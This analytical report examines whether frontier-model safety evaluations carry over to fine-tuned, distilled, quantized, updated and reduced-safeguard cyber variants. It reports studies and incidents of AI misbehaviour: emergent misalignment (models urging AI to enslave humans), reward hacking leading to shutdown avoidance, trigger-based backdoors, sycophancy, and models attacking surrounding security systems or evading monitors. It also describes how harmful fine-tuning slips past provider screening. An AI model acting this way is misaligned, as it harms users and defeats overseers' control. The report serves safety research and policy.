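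Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the damage to safety comes from poor training settings, such as too high a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). In their tests, better settings cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% with no loss of usefulness. They used open-weight models, but the fix should be even easier to apply through an API, because the provider controls the training software and could set safe defaults for everyone.

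OpenAI's capability tests already use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so a customer's model that refuses less after fine-tuning should be no more capable than the one OpenAI tested. But its safeguards are weaker. If OpenAI cleared a High-capability model partly because it resists jailbreaks, that evidence applies to the original weights and may not apply to the customer's.

### Emergent misalignment

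In February 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported a stranger side effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user about them. Nothing in the data concerned ethics, politics or the future of AI.

The researchers then asked the tuned model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what to try when bored. It sometimes answered that AI should enslave humans, or gave the bored user dangerous suggestions. A separate copy of GPT-4o scored the answers. On eight questions the researchers had selected, the tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the ordinary GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions they had chosen in advance, the tuned model's rate was about 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate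 of what an ordinary user would see, since the eight selected questions showed the effect well.

The controls make the study convincing. A copy trained on secure code showed no such behaviour, so training on code was not the cause. Another copy also stayed well behaved after training on the same insecure answers, but in its training examples the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself. A model that learned to slip flaws into a trusting user's program seems to have learned something general about what sort of assistant it was.

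The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a copy trained to comply with harmful requests. That copy accepted about 65% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but it rarely produced malicious content that nobody had asked for. The insecure-code model accepted only about 4% of the requests but gave bad answers to innocent questions. A provider that checks only whether a customer's model still refuses harmful requests could therefore miss this problem.

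In another experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a particular marker. The resulting model misbehaved about half the time with the marker and almost never without it, so a general safety test would have missed the problem.

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car repair. They also produced it in a reasoning model through reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded wrong answers. When they compared the model's internal activity before and after training, they found a pattern that had become much stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model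 misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better, which is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour.

Training the misaligned model on just a few hundred good examples restored its normal behaviour, even when the examples came from a different subject. The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect data in different proportions. Misalignment appeared only once the incorrect share reached a threshold, which ranged from a quarter to three quarters depending on the subject. This is reassuring for most customers. A company that trains a model on its own old code will include some security holes, but probably in fewer than half the files.

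Other researchers have since shown that the effect doesn't depend on GPT-4o or on code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared in a model with only half a billion parameters. In one experiment, a low-rank correction with r = 1, the smallest possible, was enough to cause it, so training only a small add-on doesn't prevent the effect. Betley and colleagues published an extended version of their study in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

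*School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor, Chua and colleagues, tested something closer to what a customer might do by accident. They trained GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of cheating on small, harmless tasks, such as satisfying a grader's literal rule while ignoring its purpose. The model then expressed a wish to rule and tried to avoid being shut down. OpenAI warns customers that reinforcement fine-tuning can teach a model to exploit a poorly designed grader, but presents this as a quality problem, when it may also be a safety problem. Taylor and colleagues trained the model on written examples rather than through reinforcement, however, so their study doesn't show how often a poorly designed grader would have this effect.

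A customer's misaligned model is usually a danger to that customer's own users first. Emergent misalignment changes a model's tendencies, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are based on its capabilities. Misalignment becomes relevant to those thresholds when a model is both capable and able to act on its own. Nobody has shown that misalignment a customer introduced by accident would lead to severe harm in such a model, but the possibility is a reason to worry more about fine-tuning GPT-5 than GPT-4.1 nano.

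### What OpenAI's rule asks for

Under section 3.2, enabling fine-tuning can trigger a review of OpenAI's decision to open the service. The framework does not commit OpenAI to testing the models customers then produce for dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's framework lists several claims that a Safeguards Report could include about a High model. One is that the model refuses harmful tasks and resists jailbreaks, and another is that it consistently applies human values in new situations. Both depend on the weights, and the experiments on refusals and emergent misalignment show that customer training can undermine them. Two other claims, that monitors will catch malicious users in time and that only trustworthy people have access, don't depend on the weights in the same way. A Safeguards Report that relied mainly on refusals should therefore count as out of date once customers can retrain the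 model, while one built on monitoring might remain valid with few changes.

OpenAI treats GPT-5 as High capability in biology, and customers approved by Microsoft can fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. Restricted access is a real safeguard, and OpenAI may have reviewed this training carefully before Microsoft began offering it. But the customer guides describe content checks and no biology test, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has measured how much such training could add to the model's biology capabilities.

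The copy of o4-mini that OpenAI tuned for misuse is at least relevant here, because o4-mini was the only model OpenAI let customers train with reinforcement learning. OpenAI could presumably change the model more than a customer could, since it had its own tools and data, so the copy should give a rough upper estimate of the risk from the fine-tuning service.

### Are screening, monitoring and bans enough?

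The providers have good reasons for their approach. A popular service produces thousands of customer models, nearly all of them for tasks such as sorting support tickets. Running a full set of biology and hacking tests on each would be very expensive, and the tests need experts who are already scarce. The provider also keeps the weights, so it can monitor how a customer uses the model, block answers, close the account and delete the model.

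Price isn't much of a barrier to a determined attacker. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* puts the cost of reinforcement training at $100 an hour, plus the cost of any model used as a grader, so a million dollars would buy close to 10,000 hours. The main barrier is that the provider can see what the attacker is doing.

Screening training data works best when the data looks harmful. Laboratory protocols from a would-be poisoner can look just like those from a biotech company, and the insecure code that produced emergent misalignment looked like ordinary bad code when read line by line. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) treats deliberate misuse of fine-tuning services as an open vulnerability, and researchers have repeatedly got harmful training past providers' checks.

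The paper proposes an AI agent that audits each job by inspecting the data and questioning the model before and after training. In its tests, the agent caught about 56% of harmful jobs and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. If a service ran 10,000 jobs and 20 were malicious (both numbers are invented), the agent would catch about 11 and wrongly flag about 100 harmless jobs, so roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. A human team could review the 111 flagged jobs, but the agent would still miss nine malicious ones, which monitoring would have to catch.

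Monitoring can miss customers who don't know that their own model has become less safe. A firm whose model has lost some of its refusals, or has picked up a toxic persona from bad data, isn't breaking any rule and won't look suspicious, so account bans don't help. Better training settings and some safe examples mixed into every job would help, and the provider can add both without involving the customer.

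For deliberate misuse, it is better to compare monitoring alone with monitoring plus one serious test of each base model. Before opening the service, OpenAI or Microsoft could turn off the screening and train a few copies of the model for dangerous tasks, using only the methods and amounts of data that customers will have. If those copies stay well below the High threshold, the company can reasonably rely on content checks and monitoring for customers. If any copy crosses the threshold, the screening would have to stop almost every attempt at misuse, and the company should probably restrict access to customers it has vetted. The test would take a handful of copies per base model, regardless of the number of customers.

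## Whether test results carry over to distilled, compressed and updated models

Footnote 6 of OpenAI's framework lets the company rely on a parent model's test results when it releases a derivative, as long as the parent was below High. The case that this is safe is strong for compressed copies, fairly strong for small distilled models, and weak for models that have had further training.

### The inference behind footnote 6

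OpenAI has not spelled out its reasoning, but it presumably goes like this:

1. The parent model tested below High.
2. The derivative is no more capable than the parent.
3. Therefore, the derivative is below High too and needs nothing further.

OpenAI measures the first premise and assumes the second. The second is also stricter than it needs to be, because a derivative can improve and still stay below the threshold. As before, S is the parent's test score, g the elicitation gap and T the danger threshold. Let d be the difference between the derivative's score and the parent's. If g is the same for both models, OpenAI can safely skip the test when

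S + g + d < T

Suppose, with invented numbers, that T is 60% and g is 5 points. A derivative whose parent scored 30% could gain 24 points and still be below the threshold, while one whose parent scored 52% would reach it with a gain of 3 points. But OpenAI makes an exception only for "a significant increase in capability", and few people would call 3 points significant. The exception should instead depend on the parent's distance from the threshold, which OpenAI should roughly know from the parent's Capabilities Report.

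Quantization should leave d at about zero, and distillation alone will normally make it negative. Further training can make it positive, and reinforcement learning on a narrow skill could do so while scores on general benchmarks barely change.

Small updates can also add up. Ten 2-point increases raise the score by 20, though none looks significant by itself. OpenAI doesn't specify whether it measures an increase from the last model it tested or from the previous version. Suppose it tests model A, derives B from A without testing B, and then derives C from B. Read literally, the footnote doesn't cover C, because OpenAI never determined that B was below High. OpenAI could argue that the footnote covers C because C also descends from A, which is fair if it compares C with A.

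A derivative can also be as capable as its parent but refuse less often or treat users differently. These differences matter most for derivatives of models rated High, whose Safeguards Reports may rely on refusals, and for harms too small for the framework to cover.

### Quantized copies

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes 4-bit copies as nearly as capable as their originals. Kaya also found that 8-bit copies of three small chat models gave almost the same probability to a set of harmless reference answers as their originals did. This supports OpenAI's presumption about capability, but refusals are less stable.

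Many people who compress a model check that its answers are still good and assume that it still refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on six open-weight models with up to about 7 billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a Llama model with about a billion parameters, whose quality score rose by 8 points. The damage occurred mostly in two popular 4-bit formats, AWQ and GPTQ. In formats with five or more bits per weight, refusals changed by less than 3 points, as judged by an AI model. A second AI judge agreed with the first on about 90% of the answers it checked and confirmed every dangerous case.

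Kaya found smaller changes, in both directions. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts, and its 4-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The original Qwen2.5-3B and its 4-bit copy differed only when Kaya forced their replies to begin with a few compliant words. The original then produced harmful content 18.0% of the time and the copy 24.2%. A third model showed no significant change.

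Kadadekar had tested AWQ and GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B and found that they refused harmful requests more than 20 points *less* often. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different copies, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But Kaya also ran an experiment that helps explain why audits disagree. If W is the original set of weights and E is the rounding error, the 4-bit copy is W + E. Kaya built other versions by adding half the error, adding twice the error, or subtracting it:

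W + aE, with a = ½, 2 or −1

Llama's behaviour changed more as Kaya added more of the rounding error, and subtracting the error appeared to push the behaviour the other way. Random errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero. The change in refusals therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy, so two 4-bit copies of the same model can behave differently. Adding only half the error reduced Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points, although its predictions on ordinary text hardly changed.

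Kaya concludes that developers should compare each compressed copy with its original on a large set of prompts. The judge rated even the harmless 8-bit copies' answers differently from the originals' on 3% to 10% of prompts, though those changes mostly cancelled out. Kadadekar suggests a less demanding first check, based on how the wording of a model's refusals changes. It flagged all nine dangerous cases and one borderline case, and put about half of the compressed copies in a low-risk group. That is promising, but Kadadekar set the check's cut-offs on the same data, so it may do worse on other models.

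Neither study measured skill in biology or hacking, and frontier models are far larger than the models tested. Weaker refusals shouldn't distort OpenAI's capability tests, which use a version that almost never refuses. But a developer that tested only the ordinary model could be misled, because a compressed copy might score higher only because it refuses fewer questions.

### Distilled models and subliminal learning

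A student model that learns only from its teacher is unlikely to become more capable than the teacher. This assumption is weaker if the developer then trains the student with reinforcement learning, or if the student learned from several teachers and OpenAI tested only one of them.

It is harder to predict which of the teacher's habits the student will pick up. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the answers made up entirely of numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often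 than before. The original study found this effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using OpenAI's fine-tuning API, but less consistently in open-weight models.

Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open-weight models, using 10,000 examples per dataset, and found the effect fragile. In one test, they trained a student with low-rank adaptation (LoRA, r = 32), which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only about 20% when the researchers changed the system prompt and 13% when they removed it. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they call it an artefact of LoRA.

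That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect while training all the weights of a 160-million-parameter model. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be related, using comparison students that had learned from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student preferred its teacher's animal more strongly than any comparison student did, and how large the gain typically was in those cases. Pythia and OLMo are two families of open research models.

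| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

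Distilling a flagship into a small model most closely resembles the case in the fourth row. The effect there is usually slight, but the largest gain was 44.8 points, so a developer can't assume it will be negligible. Tang and colleagues also tried training the student on the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, instead of on finished text. Developers often train small models this way, and it passed traits to the student more consistently and with less training.

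Most of these experiments concern a harmless trait, a preference for a particular animal. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also covers a tendency to give malicious responses. On average, five tokens in each training example accounted for about 71% of the signal for that tendency. This concentration suggests a possible defence, because earlier researchers weakened the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which differently biased teachers disagreed.

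No student in these studies learned a dangerous skill from lists of numbers, so the studies are not evidence against the capability premise in footnote 6. They do show that removing every harmful example from the training data doesn't guarantee a well-behaved student. The choice of teacher also matters. For instance, a developer that used a helpful-only version as the teacher would have good reason to check whether the student still refused harmful requests.

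No developer's tests cover the copies that outsiders distil without permission. If the original was well below the High threshold, a weaker copy probably is too. But a copy of a High model could have many of the same skills without the developer's filters, monitoring or account bans. It also might not refuse harmful requests unless its maker trained it to.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models fine-tuned from the two gpt-oss models to label content according to a written policy, such as a forum's rules on harassment. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) explains that the company added no biological or cybersecurity data during fine-tuning. OpenAI therefore decided that its earlier worst-case study of gpt-oss also applied to the new models, and it reported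 no new tests of dangerous capabilities.

I think this was the right decision, though OpenAI left out the best argument for it, which is that the gpt-oss models were already public. An attacker who wanted to train a model for hacking could start from those, and a version trained to sort forum posts would offer little advantage. The evidence is a bit weaker for the smaller safeguard model, because Wallace and colleagues had tuned only the larger gpt-oss for misuse. OpenAI had to assume both that the small gpt-oss was no more dangerous than the large one and that the new training had added nothing dangerous.

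The reason OpenAI gave would be less convincing for other models. The misuse-tuned gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management, which training on ordinary programming projects could fix without any cybersecurity data. A coding model trained this way might become much better at hacking, even though OpenAI could truthfully report that it had added no hacking data.

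The safeguard models also show how much a derivative can gain on a narrow task. On OpenAI's internal test of applying several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss model was right 32.5% of the time, its fine-tuned version 46.3%, and GPT-5's reasoning model 43.2%. Labelling content is harmless, but a similar gain of almost 14 points on a dangerous skill could easily take a model over a threshold. The result also shows that a small model can outperform a larger one at the task it was trained for.

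OpenAI did rerun its ordinary safety tests, in case people used the models as chatbots, which it advises against. Most scores were close to those of the parents, and some improved, but several fell:

| Test | Model size | Parent | Safeguard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in conversations about self-harm intentions | Larger | 95.0% | 86.4% |
| Safe answers to requests about violent crime | Smaller | 74.4% | 65.7% |
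| Resisting a user who tries to override the operator's instructions | Smaller | 63.9% | 51.2% |

OpenAI had trained the new models to put the operator's instructions above the user's, yet they tended to be worse at this than their parent models. OpenAI says more research is needed to understand why. If it couldn't predict this from the training, it probably couldn't have predicted it from the parent models' results either. OpenAI could afford to run the tests on a specialised product that it didn't intend for chat, so cost is a weak reason to skip them on a mainstream one.

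### GPT-4.1 and the small versions of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, although it said the model was better at programming than some of its existing models. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025).

OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-4.1 was a looser version of the carry-over inference. OpenAI put the model in a category that it thought didn't need a report, rather than arguing that the model was no more capable than a tested parent. A model can be behind the frontier overall and still be better than earlier models at programming, which is closely related to hacking. OpenAI may have tested this privately, but readers had no results to check.

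OpenAI released GPT-4.1 a day before version 2 of the framework, while the beta was still in force, although CyberScoop called it the first model released since OpenAI changed its approach to testing. Even under version 2, OpenAI might not have had to publish its results for GPT-4.1, because it promises to do so only for "major deployments".

SplxAI, a company that sells tests for weaknesses in AI systems, soon tested GPT-4.1 and found that it was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse. The company had some interest in finding problems, but OpenAI had published nothing to compare with its result. When GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test on which GPT-4o mini and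 o3 did better. These tests all measure safeguards, so they don't show whether GPT-4.1 was better at anything dangerous.

OpenAI handled GPT-5 better. In August 2025 it published one system card for the whole family, including the mini and nano versions, one of which replaced GPT-4.1 nano. The card focuses on the two main models and puts evaluations of the others in an appendix. This seems a sensible way to report on small models, since it adds little work for the developer and lets readers compare each version with the larger ones.

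### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Updates are the hardest case for the presumption, because developers make them often and each one seems minor. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

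OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. It often tests many small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model. The changes in this update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

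The combined model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the launch.

The update shows that the combined effect of small changes isn't always the sum of their separate effects. If two changes can each look good alone but cause problems together, adding up their separate values of d won't give a reliable total, and OpenAI has to measure the combined model. The update isn't a counterexample to footnote 6, since nobody has suggested that it made GPT-4o better at biology or hacking.

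That matters because OpenAI wrote that, at the time, it tested "potentially frontier models" for severe risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It didn't say whether it had counted this update as one of those models. If it hadn't, the review that missed the flattery would also have included no test that could detect a rise in dangerous capability.

In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler agreed that OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, but wondered what the tests would have shown. Tests may miss the problem, as OpenAI's automated tests and user trials did.

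OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and to add sycophancy tests. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It has at least partly followed through. For GPT-5.1, an update of GPT-5, it published a system card addendum with new results from its basic safety tests, which now cover how a model responds to users who show signs of delusions or mania, or who are becoming emotionally dependent on it.

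OpenAI could apply the same lesson to dangerous capabilities by running its automated biology and hacking tests on every major update and comparing the results with those of the last fully tested model. If OpenAI compared each update only with the one before, it could miss a slow rise in these capabilities, even if it ran every test.

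## Versions with fewer safeguards for selected users

Developers also make versions of a model for selected customers whose work the ordinary safeguards would block. A consultant hired to test a hospital's network asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to break into it, so a model that refuses the intruder will often refuse the consultant too. The developer can relax the refusals, the filters or both for the consultant, and rely instead on checking the customer's identity.

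If the developer changes only the safeguards, the parent's capability result should carry over. It may describe the relaxed version more accurately than it describes the public one, because developers test for dangerous capabilities with most refusals removed. For example, the hacking scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) measure what Astra can do with the access that approved defenders get, not in its default setting. The safeguard assessment doesn't carry over, because evidence that the public model resists jailbreaks is irrelevant to a version whose users don't need them.

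### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It offered a fine-tuned model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to those who accepted the strictest checks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models.

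In August, OpenAI set up two tiers of access for defenders under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives models trained for security work to customers who need to develop working attacks on systems they have permission to test. OpenAI verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations about their work.

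The filters mattered much less than the training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests that each version completed. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and the version available through Daybreak Blue completed only 2.0% because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI can switch filters off for a single account, but to reach 95.0% it had to make a new set of weights, which someone could steal.

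OpenAI has released four of these specialist models:

| Model and date in 2026 | What OpenAI changed | What OpenAI published about testing it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber, April | Fewer refusals, and new skills such as analysing compiled software | The announcement mentions no separate assessment |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, May | Mainly fewer refusals | The announcement mentions no separate assessment |
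| GPT-5.6-Cyber, August | Fewer refusals, and training in finding flaws and exploiting them | A High rating in the announcement, with a system card promised for later |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Training in finding and confirming flaws, and in staying within the permitted scope | A Critical rating and its own system card at launch |

It was reasonable to rely on the parent model's result for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which went first to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company had trained the model mainly to be more permissive and didn't intend to make it significantly more capable. That describes an aim rather than a measurement, but a quick run of the existing hacking tests could have confirmed that the model wasn't significantly more capable.

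GPT-5.4-Cyber is harder to excuse, because OpenAI advertised it as having additional capabilities. Its parent model was already rated High, so footnote 6 didn't apply and the remaining question was whether the variant had reached Critical. It almost certainly hadn't, since OpenAI later rated the more advanced GPT-5.6-Cyber below Critical. But in April, readers had only the parent's rating to judge by.

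OpenAI tested GPT-5.6-Cyber before launch, with mixed results. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks in one test. It did worse at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to shorter reports, and on a harder attack test when both models had 300 turns. The Next Web concluded that the specialist was better at a narrow offensive task but not at the whole job. A single figure for how much a derivative differs from its parent would hide these differences, so the developer has to check the skills that its threat model depends on.

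GPT-6 Cyber is more worrying. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing CyberScoop, reports OpenAI's claim that the model outperforms Astra on most hacking tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". That is close to the comparison Adler's argument needs, because it sets refusals aside and looks at what specialist training adds. Training gpt-oss on a few hundred puzzles had added almost nothing. The GPT-6 Cyber result comes from OpenAI's own benchmarks, and it would isolate the effect of fine-tuning only if both models started from the same weights. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a general model's score is always close to the best a specialised one could achieve.

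The specialist models also resemble the misuse-tuned copies that OpenAI promised in 2023 to test. They are more polished and have a legitimate purpose, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to build attacks and removed most of its refusals. By selling to defenders, the company now also produces some of the evidence Adler wanted on hacking. Daybreak provides no such evidence for biology.

### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

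In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is for general use. Claude Mythos 5, which has some of Fable's safeguards switched off, is for a restricted group of cyber defenders in a programme called Project Glasswing. Nachez explains in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic applies these safeguards when the model runs, as a layer separate from the weights.

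Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers both, as the June card did for the earlier pair. Mythos has no separate report and hardly needs one, because a joint card shows in one place what the model can do and which protections each group of users gets.

Anthropic also openly relies on results from one version to predict the behaviour of another. It found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expects a similar level in Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same. This inference is much safer than assuming that a distilled model behaves like its teacher. It is also cautious, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.

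The inference doesn't establish how well Fable's safeguards work, and these safeguards can change while the weights stay the same. Anthropic revised the June card to describe a safeguard that routes certain requests to an Opus model, which belongs to another line of Claude models. For those requests, Mythos 5's results don't indicate what answer the user will get.

OpenAI has a sensible rule for a similar case, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is GPT-5.5 running with more computing power in parallel. In the system card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the difference could materially affect the risks or the safeguards needed. Footnote 6 would be better if it used this standard, which covers safeguards as well as capability.

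A weakness of Anthropic's design is that anyone who stole Fable's weights would in effect have Mythos, because the outer safeguards are not in the weights. OpenAI's public models have more of their refusals in the weights, so a thief would first have to train those refusals away. The gpt-oss study suggests this is a small obstacle for anyone with the right skills, so both companies have to guard their public models about as carefully as their restricted ones.

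### Government versions

Anthropic sells Claude Gov, a custom set of models, to American national-security agencies. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product as saying the models can run in top-secret environments. Only customers who work in classified settings can use them.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, the models refuse less when handling classified material, are more proficient in languages important to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. The language improvement is unlikely to bring a model closer to a danger threshold, but the cybersecurity improvement might, depending on how Anthropic achieved it.

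Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same rigorous safety testing as its other models, but its announcement doesn't link to a separate report. Some secrecy is understandable, because a list of what the models will do for an intelligence agency could reveal how the agency works. A statement that Anthropic had rerun its biology and hacking tests, and that no rating had changed, would reveal little about the agency's work.

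OpenAI supplies many government users through its cyber programme. According to Fortune (2026), the first testers with full access to Astra's hacking abilities included the US government, and OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among the users of its cyber models. These customers are easy to identify, but confirming that a customer is a government agency doesn't establish that it will use the model only for defence.

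### Test versions and the Hugging Face incident

Developers keep some versions with relaxed safeguards internal, such as the helpful-only versions that their staff run in capability tests. Models of this kind, with reduced cyber refusals, were involved in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the versions it used to measure risk were more dangerous than its public products. The incident shows that a test version can cause harm even if nobody steals it or uses it maliciously. It doesn't prove that reduced refusals were the main cause, because OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of refusals from that of the other protections.

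OpenAI then built a test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs in one simulated setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation, which give a model more incentive to cheat than ordinary work does. But developers need hard tasks to find the limits of a strong model, so the setting is realistic for capability testing.

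Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a test of this type, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That would mean about 7 violations in 10,000 runs instead of 551. But OpenAI had included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, so the model may do less well in situations that look different.

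The incident is a weak reason to give up refusal-free tests, because the models would be just as capable if OpenAI didn't measure their capabilities. It would be better to remove only the protections that hide the capability and keep or strengthen the rest. Before the incident, OpenAI's closest monitoring didn't cover every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI disclosed in August that it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

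Monitoring alone won't be enough. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, which may be too late to stop a fast model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. Isolation from the internet and from other systems therefore has to be the main safeguard.

### What vetting replaces and what it misses

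Unlike refusals and filters, which are based on the request, vetting is based on who the user is. That makes sense for hacking, where a request often looks the same whether its purpose is good or bad. OpenAI also tightens safeguards for some users, by making Astra refuse more for accounts it considers higher risk.

Vetting can fail even if OpenAI approves only honest people. Criminals may steal an approved account, which is why OpenAI made hardware security keys compulsory for individual Daybreak accounts from September. An employee of an approved firm may misuse its access. The number of customers matters a great deal here. Let q be the chance that a given customer's access leads to misuse within a year, and n the number of customers. If the cases are independent, the chance of at least one misuse is

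P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each customer had an independent 0.1% chance of misusing the model (an invented figure), the chance of at least one doing so would be about 4% with 40 customers and about 99% with 5,000. Anthropic gave roughly 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), whereas thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. This comparison may understate Anthropic's risk, because each organisation may have many users. Most misuse would fall far short of a catastrophe, but a vetting process that works well for a few dozen customers may be too weak for a few thousand.

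As access spreads, OpenAI also knows less about its customers. In April it acknowledged that it may have less direct visibility into users and their purposes on other companies' platforms, and that access there might come with limits. In August it began offering both Daybreak tiers through Amazon's cloud (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026). OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes security companies building the models into their own products and services, which requires OpenAI to trust both the companies and how they choose their customers.

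An honest customer can also lose control of the model. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding tool to turn on automatic review of risky actions, but in August it did not require them to. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour and more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk activity. These measures are more useful than further identity checks because the danger in this case comes from the model.

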